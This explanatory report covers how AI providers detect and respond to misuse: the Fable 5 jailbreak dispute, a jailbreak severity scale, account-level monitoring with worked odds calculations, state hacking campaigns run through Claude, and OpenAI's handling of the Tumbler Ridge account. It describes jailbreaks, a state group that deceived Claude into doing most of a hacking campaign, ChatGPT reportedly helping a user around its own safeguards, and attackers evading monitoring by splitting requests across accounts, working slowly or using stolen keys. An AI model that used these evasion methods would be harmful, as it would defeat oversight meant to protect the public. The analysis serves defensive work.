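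In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the letter did not specify a concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no leading provider could release a model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. UK AISI's test results support this argument, since its testers had found universal jailbreaks, not just narrow ones, in every system they examined. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

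Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested whether the jailbreak had unlocked abilities that other models lacked. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found and Amazon had reported. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

This is good evidence that Amazon's results were harmless in themselves, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and says the code contained publicly known flaws and others the researchers had planted. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, the test can't show whether the jailbreak would also uncover flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

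Moussouris mainly objected that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence, and that attackers would use foreign and open-weight models, which the controls didn't cover. She serves on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

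About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Jeremy Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reports that they argued Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the tenfold difference from Opus 4.8 in the Firefox results, but it may well be true of the flaws in Amazon's report. Kahn also notes that attackers could use the same results as defenders. Moussouris doesn't deny this, but she thinks defenders gain more.

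The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says Anthropic received no details and never refused a fix, while another source says it brushed off the government's concerns. If Anthropic did treat the report as trivial that Friday, it was probably right that the flaws were minor. But officials couldn't have verified that in an afternoon, and a temporary pause would have harmed Anthropic less than the shutdown did.

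### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks. Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how the classifier would handle a new variation. The image detector had a similar figure, a 98.5% detection rate, and it failed completely once attackers targeted it. An attacker can also keep trying, although Anthropic says that attempts rarely get through and that the answers they produce aren't detailed enough to help.

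The new classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, even though Anthropic gives debugging as an example of benign use. Anthropic hasn't said how much more often. Moussouris had predicted the increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that organisations without access to Mythos 5 would now do more of their defensive work with a weaker model. She also expected other American companies to make their safeguards stricter to avoid facing export controls themselves.

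Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment implies that the original safeguards were already strong when the government forced the model off the market, which makes the order harder to defend on technical grounds.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to warn it promptly about significant jailbreaks. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No American law required a company to get such approval before releasing a model. One person familiar with the events had already described the arrangement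 to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had argued about how serious the jailbreak was without any agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It calls the scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, and scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
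- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were three, a level 4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak.

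Adding the scores can rank a dangerous jailbreak too low. A jailbreak that reveals one devastating flaw but is known only to a trusted researcher scores zero for both breadth and discoverability, so it could rank below a well-known trick that gives modest help with many tasks. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise, but never lower, the level that the sum produces. They can raise it, for example, when a jailbreak exposes a critical new flaw in widely used software.

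Capability gain matters more than the other axes, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that many programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as more severe if it had let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. A jailbreak that got a model to find it today would be level 0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

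By this standard the jailbreak in Amazon's report would presumably be level 0, since weaker models could do everything in it. The scale rests on the same reasonable argument that Anthropic had made against the export control, that blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can use another. But each company measures its jailbreaks against what the others have released, so as all their models improve, a jailbreak that once counted as serious drops to level 0, even though an attacker with today's ordinary tools may be far more dangerous than one with the tools of 2021.

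The scale also needs someone to apply it. Anthropic is inviting comments on the draft, but the post doesn't propose an independent body to settle disputes. In June, the company and the government reached opposite conclusions from the same finding about the gain in capability. A shared definition would have made their disagreement more precise, but each would still have had to trust the other's tests.

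### Letting biology questions back in

While Anthropic made its cybersecurity classifiers stricter, it was working to loosen the ones for biology. On earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it blocked nearly the whole subject, partly because it had begun to worry about well-funded groups doing advanced research as well as novices.

An exercise before the launch suggests why. Six teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in using language models, designed defences against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant diseases. Independent experts judged that two of the three teams without such a specialist did better than all three teams with one. This result is consistent with the model making up for missing specialist knowledge, but six teams are far too few to measure that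 effect.

Blocking all of biology had let Anthropic release the model early, but making the classifier more precise took several more weeks. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Customers can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms, lab results or biology homework with far fewer interruptions, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

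Of every 1,000 biology requests that triggered a fallback before the change, about 150 still would. Those 150 come disproportionately from professionals, because Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom toxins. Someone planning an attack could ask for help with the same work in the same words. Anthropic has therefore set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which checks who professionals are and then gives them access to its models with looser biology safeguards.

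## Misuse spread over many requests: hacking campaigns and account-level monitoring

A provider can learn who a customer is from an identity check, but it may need to see many requests to tell what the customer is doing. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-backed group was using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

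The group had misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Each task looked legitimate on its own because companies that test their clients' defences also search networks for weaknesses and check whether passwords work. Anthropic noticed the group because the activity went on for so long. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, several every second. That speed can't have been enough to identify an attack, since many honest customers also use software that sends requests faster than a person could.

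Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It also improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Earlier detection is needed because the group launched its campaign before Anthropic noticed.

### How weak evidence adds up

A provider can combine evidence from many requests in much the same way that Graham's spam filter combined evidence from words. It starts with the odds that a customer is an attacker. For each request, it multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more often attackers send such a request than ordinary customers do:

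odds after n requests = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose one customer in a million is an attacker, and every request the provider sees has a ratio of 1.5. The odds then grow like this:

| Requests | Odds that the customer is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 670,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 17,000 |
| 20 | 1 to 300 |
| 34 | about even |
| 46 | 126 to 1 |

The 34 comes from dividing the logarithm of a million by the logarithm of 1.5. In Greenblatt's plan, the classifiers had to flag at least one of an attacker's queries. Here no one query is suspicious enough to flag, but after 34 requests the provider has good reason to look at the account.

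Real attackers would usually need more requests than this to stand out, because much of what they send looks ordinary. Suppose requests about networks make up 30% of an attacker's traffic and 20% of an ordinary customer's. Each of these requests has a ratio of 1.5, but every other request has a ratio of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, which slightly lowers the odds that the account belongs to an attacker. The odds for an attacker's account then rise by only about 2.9% per request on average, and reach even after about 490 requests. Software that sends two requests a second would reach that point in four minutes, while a person who sends ten a day would take seven weeks.

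The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. Someone fixing a network tool may send 34 similar requests for one innocent reason, and a provider that multiplies all 34 ratios counts the same evidence repeatedly.

The provider can learn only so much from requests, even independent ones. Suppose the million customers include 1,000 professional security testers whose requests look just like the attacker's. More requests will help the provider separate the attacker and the testers from everyone else, but the odds that any one of them is the attacker will never rise above 1 to 1,000.

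### What Anthropic's investigators found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Their AI agents kept records of targets and stolen passwords between sessions, so a monitor that read one session would have seen only a small part of the campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but doesn't say how it first found the group.

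In a second case, which involved no hacking, an employee of a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic found the case hard to detect because price enquiries, tender documents and searches for suppliers seem "individually mundane". Most of the requests were, but the employee also had Claude write briefings that openly described how to get around European trade controls. A classifier could have recognised each of these briefings on its own. Anthropic banned the account and now watches for attempts to open new ones.

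Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance software. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions, though the company gives no refusal rate for those sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, which belonged to 16 separate organisations on its system, each with a single user.

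A single blocked request can start an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked Claude from helping with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators looked further because the work was planned for a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm.

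In another case, a French advertising agency was using Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that several of the sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Each article might have passed for ordinary journalism, and a classifier that processed only the conversations would not have had the publication times, which were on the public web.

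These cases can't show what share of misuse account-level monitoring catches. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed. The September report also says that only one of its cases, which involved distillation, included misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits its stronger safeguards for the lack of cyber misuse on these models. That may be right, but Fable 5 came out only in June, and a skilled attacker would be harder to detect as well as to block.

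### Several accounts and several companies

An attacker can weaken the evidence against each account by using more than one. If someone splits 34 requests, each with a ratio of 1.5, equally between two accounts, the odds for each account reach only about 1 to 1,000. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. With that many accounts, he could have sent nearly 1,000 such requests before any one account reached even odds.

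A provider can link accounts to combine the evidence spread across them. The Bangladeshi operator's software always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions, a pattern that Anthropic could look for across accounts. The 70 fake news sites shared hosting that investigators traced to one customer. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. It expected the Bangladeshi operator to return, so it built detectors for the operator's behaviour as well as for the known accounts.

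Wrongly linking accounts can make innocent people look guilty. In two Chinese surveillance cases, Anthropic found that the operators had used the same commercial VPN server, which hides where traffic comes from. Thousands of honest customers might use such a server too. If an AI provider mistook 34 of them for one person, and each had sent a single request with a ratio of 1.5, the calculation would give even odds that this person was an attacker. A shared server is therefore weak grounds for banning accounts, though it is a reason to compare them.

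Account monitoring can also lead a provider to blame the wrong customer. Criminals steal the keys that companies' software uses to call Claude, then run their own work on the victim's account. One group of data thieves used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The keys' owners were billed for the attackers' requests, which were mixed with legitimate ones. Comparing an account with its own past use, as the Cambridge group proposed, could help here, because a retailer's chatbot doesn't normally look for weaknesses in political parties' websites. When a key has been stolen, the provider should cancel it and warn the owner instead of banning the owner.

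Linking accounts is much harder across companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that attackers seldom use only one platform, and sometimes use several AI models. In one case, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help in planning. OpenAI banned the account.

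OpenAI, like Anthropic, often bans groups of related accounts together. One romance scam aimed at Indonesian men used several ChatGPT accounts and OpenAI's service for software developers. The scammers talked about defrauding hundreds of people, and one user, asking for tax advice, gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI says it couldn't confirm the scammers' claims about their victims, because its main evidence was what they had typed.

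Another company may have the missing evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, so the companies had access to different parts of the operation. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed further leads to other companies and the authorities.

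OpenAI also tipped off Anthropic about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found an account used to mass-produce political tweets about Kenya in batches of 50. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that studies the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account used to write propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic removed the accounts in both cases and built detectors for similar behaviour.

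A good tip is valuable because it raises the starting odds that an account belongs to an attacker. If a tip narrows the search to ten accounts, one of them an attacker's, the odds for each start at 1 to 9 instead of about 1 to a million. Six requests from an account, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, are then enough to bring its odds past even. A provider can share internet addresses, names of fake companies or descriptions of behaviour without handing over its customers' conversations. But a mistaken tip could cause several companies to suspect the same innocent person, so each should check its own evidence before acting.

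Bans often work only temporarily. The people behind the biology platform regained access to Claude within days. Within weeks they were developing the platform further through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and had routed the requests Claude would refuse to other companies' models. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude, but the finished system runs on the service's own computers with a different model.

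### Why some customers forbid storage

To find patterns across requests, a provider has to keep some information from each one. But many businesses have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't normally store their prompts or the model's answers. Banks, law firms and drug companies often operate under rules that don't allow a provider's safety team to see confidential information.

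A provider could delete conversations and keep only a score. Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers but not the conversations. A score would be enough for the calculation above, because the provider only has to store the current odds and multiply them by each new ratio. It would not be enough when the danger lies in how requests fit together. A question about an office's cleaning schedule and another about its alarm system may each get a harmless score, and once the provider has deleted the text, nobody can tell that they were about the same building. The provider also can't run an improved classifier on the deleted conversations.

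This is why Anthropic keeps traffic to Fable 5 and its other strongest models for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic staff can't read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

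The time limit protects customers, but it also helps attackers who work slowly. Someone who sends one request a day, each with a ratio of 1.5, never has more than 30 requests in storage, which brings the odds to about 1 to 5. If the provider stored conversations for only a week, the odds would never rise above about 1 to 59,000. A provider would lose less of this evidence if it kept the scores for longer than the text.

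Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that customers can't normally use these models under an older zero-retention agreement. They can turn on storage for one part of their organisation and leave the rest unchanged. Many regulated companies still found the rule hard to accept, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative.

### Monitoring data that the provider doesn't hold

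Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced the result in September 2026, and a public beta followed in November. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also look for stolen passwords or keys, and for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

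When the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a case file for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this file contains no prompts or responses. The team can look up the conversations in its own storage, but employees of Anthropic and the cloud company can't read them. On Amazon's Bedrock service and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself and the data never leave its systems.

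This gives customers much, but not all, of the privacy of zero retention, because software still reads their stored conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now provide staff to deal with the alerts, work that Anthropic would otherwise do. If misuse is as rare inside a bank as elsewhere, most of those alerts will be false, but the bank's staff can recognise false alerts more easily than Anthropic's because they can ask a colleague what a project is for.

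The design may make it harder to detect an attacker who uses several companies' accounts. Each company's data sit in a separate place under separate encryption keys, and each security team sees only its own cases. Suppose a thief has stolen API keys from five companies and sends seven requests with a ratio of 1.5 through each. Together, the 35 requests would bring the odds past even, but the seven from any one company would leave the odds at about 1 to 59,000. To combine the evidence, the automated systems would have to pass at least a score from one company's data to another's.

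In September, before the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Classifiers could still check each request, but Anthropic had said that this was not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse. It presumably judged that these customers posed little risk.

### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works best when the customer wants to stop the misuse. A bank whose employee is planning a fraud, or whose key a criminal has stolen, has good reason to read the case file and act on it. But if a customer's managers are behind the misuse, they receive the file and learn that someone has noticed.

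Businesses ran several of the operations in the September threat report. The fake news sites came from an advertising agency, and Anthropic traced a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to a technology company in Istanbul. The biology platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform.

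Anthropic decides who is eligible for the new system, which reduces the danger. Large banks are regulated and audited, have a reputation to protect, and would find it hard to return under another name. The risk is greater with a company that resells access to Claude, because it may not know who its customers are and loses income whenever it bans one. Classifiers that check individual requests can still block the most obvious misuse by any of these companies.

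Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which differs in who receives the warning. OpenAI was testing it with a few customers in August. It also looks for patterns across related conversations, and the data can stay on the customer's own systems. But it sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or responses behind it, so a dishonest customer can't hide the warning from OpenAI.

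OpenAI then has the opposite problem, because it knows that something may be wrong but can't read the conversations to check. If most signals are false, suspending a hospital's access because of one could do more harm than the suspected misuse. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say what happens if a customer ignores a case file. Either company could require an explanation within a fixed time and suspend customers who don't give one. It would still have to trust the customer's account of the conversations or insist that someone independent read them.

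## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account that was not reported to the police

A provider that can read the conversations behind a flag still has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025, when its automated tools and then its employees flagged a ChatGPT account for content about gun violence. The company banned the account but concluded that the case didn't meet its standard for telling the police.

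The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

### Facts, reports and allegations

OpenAI has confirmed the ban and said that Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police about the banned account.

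Journalists have reported more, largely from unnamed sources. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police after Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Mother Jones reported in the autumn that ChatGPT helped her get around its own safeguards and advised her about an ammunition device. If that is right, the main model's refusals failed, regardless of whether the monitoring worked.

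In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September 2026, the province of British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. The province argues that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that these allegations are unproven and have not been tested in court.

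A debate among a dozen employees is consistent with the province's account, but also with a real split over a hard case. If the reviewers agreed and their managers overruled them, the problem was who had the final say, whereas disagreement among the reviewers would more likely point to a problem with the standard they had to apply. The claim about one telephone call is harder to assess because it depends on what the police would have done with the information eight months before the attack.

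In its public reply to the province, OpenAI called the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it would keep working with governments and the police, but it didn't address the claim about its leaders. It had already filed dozens of motions to dismiss lawsuits by victims and their families (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are, and that they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, answered that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account.

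School staff and students filed 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI, on top of seven from victims' families (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

On 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused OpenAI's request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. She ordered that they be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. As of 6 December they were still sealed, and no court had decided whether OpenAI was negligent. The conversations should show what OpenAI's reviewers could see in June 2025, but the reviewers' recommendations would be in the company's internal messages.

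### The decision after the flag

OpenAI's monitoring found the account in June 2025, people read the conversations, and OpenAI judged them serious enough for a ban. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the disputed decision not to report the account to the police, because the account had already been correctly flagged. One correct flag doesn't show how many dangerous accounts the classifiers miss.

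OpenAI's system for stopping banned users from opening new accounts did fail. In late February 2026, the company disclosed that it had only recently discovered Van Rootselaar's second account. Finding it earlier might have changed the decision not to report the first account to the police, since a person who comes back after a ban for violent content is more worrying than one who doesn't.

At the time of the ban, OpenAI alerted the police only when it saw an "imminent and credible" risk of serious harm to others. A threat is credible if the person may carry it out, and imminent if they may do so soon. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had known the date of the attack might have concluded that the danger wasn't imminent.

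OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring cases to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister in February 2026, it said that it could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. It wrote that the new criteria would lead it to refer the account it had banned in June 2025, a reversal that involved no change to its classifiers.

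But OpenAI made that second judgement knowing what had happened. A fairer test would be to mix the June conversations, with names removed, with those of a few hundred similar users who never hurt anyone, and ask reviewers who don't know the case which accounts they would report under the new criteria. The criteria would be a clear improvement if the reviewers picked out this account and few others. If they reported half the accounts, using the criteria to catch the next attacker would mean reporting a great many other people to the police.

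The wording has also changed less than the letter suggests. In April, OpenAI still described its test as "imminent and credible risk", with more flexibility about what counts as evidence. If an account banned eight months before an attack now meets that test, reviewers must be reading "imminent" very loosely, and users can tell little from the published standard about when OpenAI will report them.

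OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and more help directing people to local support, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Altman also agreed to apply the new criteria to earlier cases and pass on any that OpenAI should have reported. The Next Web (2026) points out that all these changes are voluntary and that OpenAI could reverse them at any time.

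### Choosing a threshold for reports

A company that reports more of the accounts it flags will catch more future attackers and also report more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose that in one year a provider's reviewers read 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, and ten of them belong to people who will attack someone. With invented figures for three possible standards, the results might look like this:

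| The provider reports an account if it contains | Accounts reported | Future attackers reported | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target, a method and a time | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| Credible signs of planning | 500 | 6 | 494 |
| Anything that seriously worries a reviewer | 2,000 | 8 | 1,992 |

The second standard catches two more attackers than the first, but it also reports 398 more people who aren't attackers, or 199 for each additional attacker. The third catches two more than the second and reports another 749 people who aren't attackers for each. Because attacks are so rare, 96 of every 100 people reported under even the strictest standard aren't attackers.

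Whether a step is worth taking depends on how much good a correct report does and how much harm a mistaken one does. Let B be the benefit of reporting a real attacker, allowing for the chance that the police fail to stop them, and let C be the harm of reporting someone else. If p is the probability that a particular user is an attacker, a report does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equally, p > C / (B + C)

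If B is 500 times C, the provider should report anyone with more than about a 0.2% chance of being an attacker. The accounts added by the second standard exceed that threshold (two in 400, or 0.5%), but those added by the third don't (two in 1,500, or about 0.13%). Someone who thought B was 1,000 times C would choose the third standard, and someone who thought it was 100 times C would choose the first. People could agree on every fact in the table and still choose different standards because they weigh lives against unjustified police visits differently. An AI company has no special qualification to settle that disagreement.

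OpenAI defended its original decision partly by pointing to C. According to MobileSyrup (2026), it argued that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy. Such harm depends a lot on what the police do. A quiet call to a parent does far less harm than armed officers at the door, so a provider could reasonably use a lower threshold if it trusted the police to call first. The provider can also take milder steps itself. OpenAI's parental controls already notify parents in rare cases when its system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager, and in April the company was planning to let adults name a trusted contact.

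The benefit B may also shrink as reports increase. Suppose the police can properly investigate 200 cases a year. Under the strictest standard, they would investigate all 100 reports, including those on all four attackers. Under the loosest standard, they would receive 2,000 reports, and if they chose 200 at random, they would on average reach fewer than one of the eight attackers. To avoid this, the provider has to rank its reports, or the police have to sort them quickly.

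The police can often do this better than the provider, because they may know things it doesn't. Suppose a user's conversations suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, and the police find that someone recently complained of threats by the user and that there is a gun in the house. If that combination is 50 times as common among attackers as among other people, the chance rises to almost 5%. This is a good argument for reporting some people whose conversations alone don't make them look very dangerous.

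### What US law allows and what it requires

OpenAI was free to report the account in June 2025 but had no clear legal duty to. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the American laws that come closest to covering AI misuse.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits when companies may access their users' communications. A company may do so if users consent, which most companies try to establish through their privacy policies, or if it has to in the ordinary course of business or to protect its own rights and property. It may give communications to the police if they have the proper legal papers, or without them if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

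OpenAI's original test looks much like this emergency exception. A provider that reports people on weaker evidence, or about a danger that is months away, may need another exception, such as consent.

The law may not cover chatbots. OpenAI cited one part of it, the Stored Communications Act, as a reason to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, but Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was deciding only whether to seal documents, so another court might disagree after fuller argument. If courts conclude that the Act doesn't apply, providers will have more freedom to warn the police, but users will lose a protection against companies that disclose their conversations for worse reasons.

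US law does require an online company that finds child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but it doesn't require the company to look for such material. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies. If the government made a company search its customers' files, however, the courts might treat the company as the government's agent, and the search could then be unconstitutional. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court upheld the reporting law because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

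Banks have a heavier burden under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires them to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*. The Court noted that the government couldn't see the records without legal process, that the rules covered particular kinds of transaction, and that the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

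| Legal model | Must the company look? | Must it tell the authorities? |
|---|---|---|
| Communications privacy law | No | No, but it may in an emergency |
| Child abuse material | No | Yes, if it finds any |
| Bank records | It must record identities and transactions | Yes, above set amounts |

### Are conversations with a chatbot like bank records?

A law that made AI providers keep records for the police would probably face a Fourth Amendment challenge, and the outcome is hard to predict. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have asked whether the government intruded on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally have no such expectation in information they voluntarily give to a third party, including bank records (*United States v. Miller*) and the telephone numbers they dial (*Smith v. Maryland*). By that reasoning, anything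 typed into ChatGPT would be unprotected, because the user has given it to OpenAI.

More recent cases have narrowed the rule. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that emails deserve more protection than ordinary business records, even when a company stores them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to the location records that mobile phone companies keep. De Mello Barreto draws three questions from *Carpenter*: how revealing the information is, how much there is and how many people it covers, and whether the company collects it automatically, so that people can't avoid it.

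Conversations with a chatbot are at least as revealing as location records. A phone's movements may suggest that its owner is seeing a psychiatrist, while a chatbot user may write down what they told the psychiatrist. Chatbots also have an enormous number of users. The argument for protection is weakest on the third question, because people choose to type each message, though de Mello Barreto expects this to change as AI becomes part of ordinary software that people need for work.

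De Mello Barreto concludes that a record-keeping law might survive a constitutional challenge but that blanket monitoring would be suspect. The commentary suggests several safeguards. Automated systems would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse. Companies wouldn't send the government unflagged conversations, and they would delete the data after a fixed time unless a court ordered otherwise. The police couldn't use what they received to pursue lesser offences.

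These limits suit weapons requests better than they suit a case like Tumbler Ridge. A legislature can list the steps in making a nerve agent and restrict a classifier to detecting those steps. It can't do the same for signs that a teenager is planning a shooting, because novelists, frightened classmates and people with unwanted violent thoughts may write many of the same things. Someone has to read a good deal of private conversation to distinguish these people from a teenager who is planning a shooting.

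### How a duty to report can discourage looking

If a company must report whatever it finds but doesn't have to look, it can avoid the duty by looking less. De Mello Barreto compares this with encryption. Meta can find and report child abuse images on public Facebook pages, but it can't see them in WhatsApp messages, which it encrypts by default. An AI company could similarly move its models onto customers' devices. It might eventually run them on encrypted text that it can't read, although that technology is still in development. Businesses that hold their own conversation data already prevent their provider from seeing much of it.

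Lawsuits can have the same effect without any new law. The province's case depends on what OpenAI's employees saw and what they decided. If OpenAI had not run a classifier for violence, there would have been no flag to debate and no decision to call negligent. A company's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to know. Plaintiffs could try to prevent this by suing companies for failing to look, but they would first have to convince a court that companies have a duty to look.

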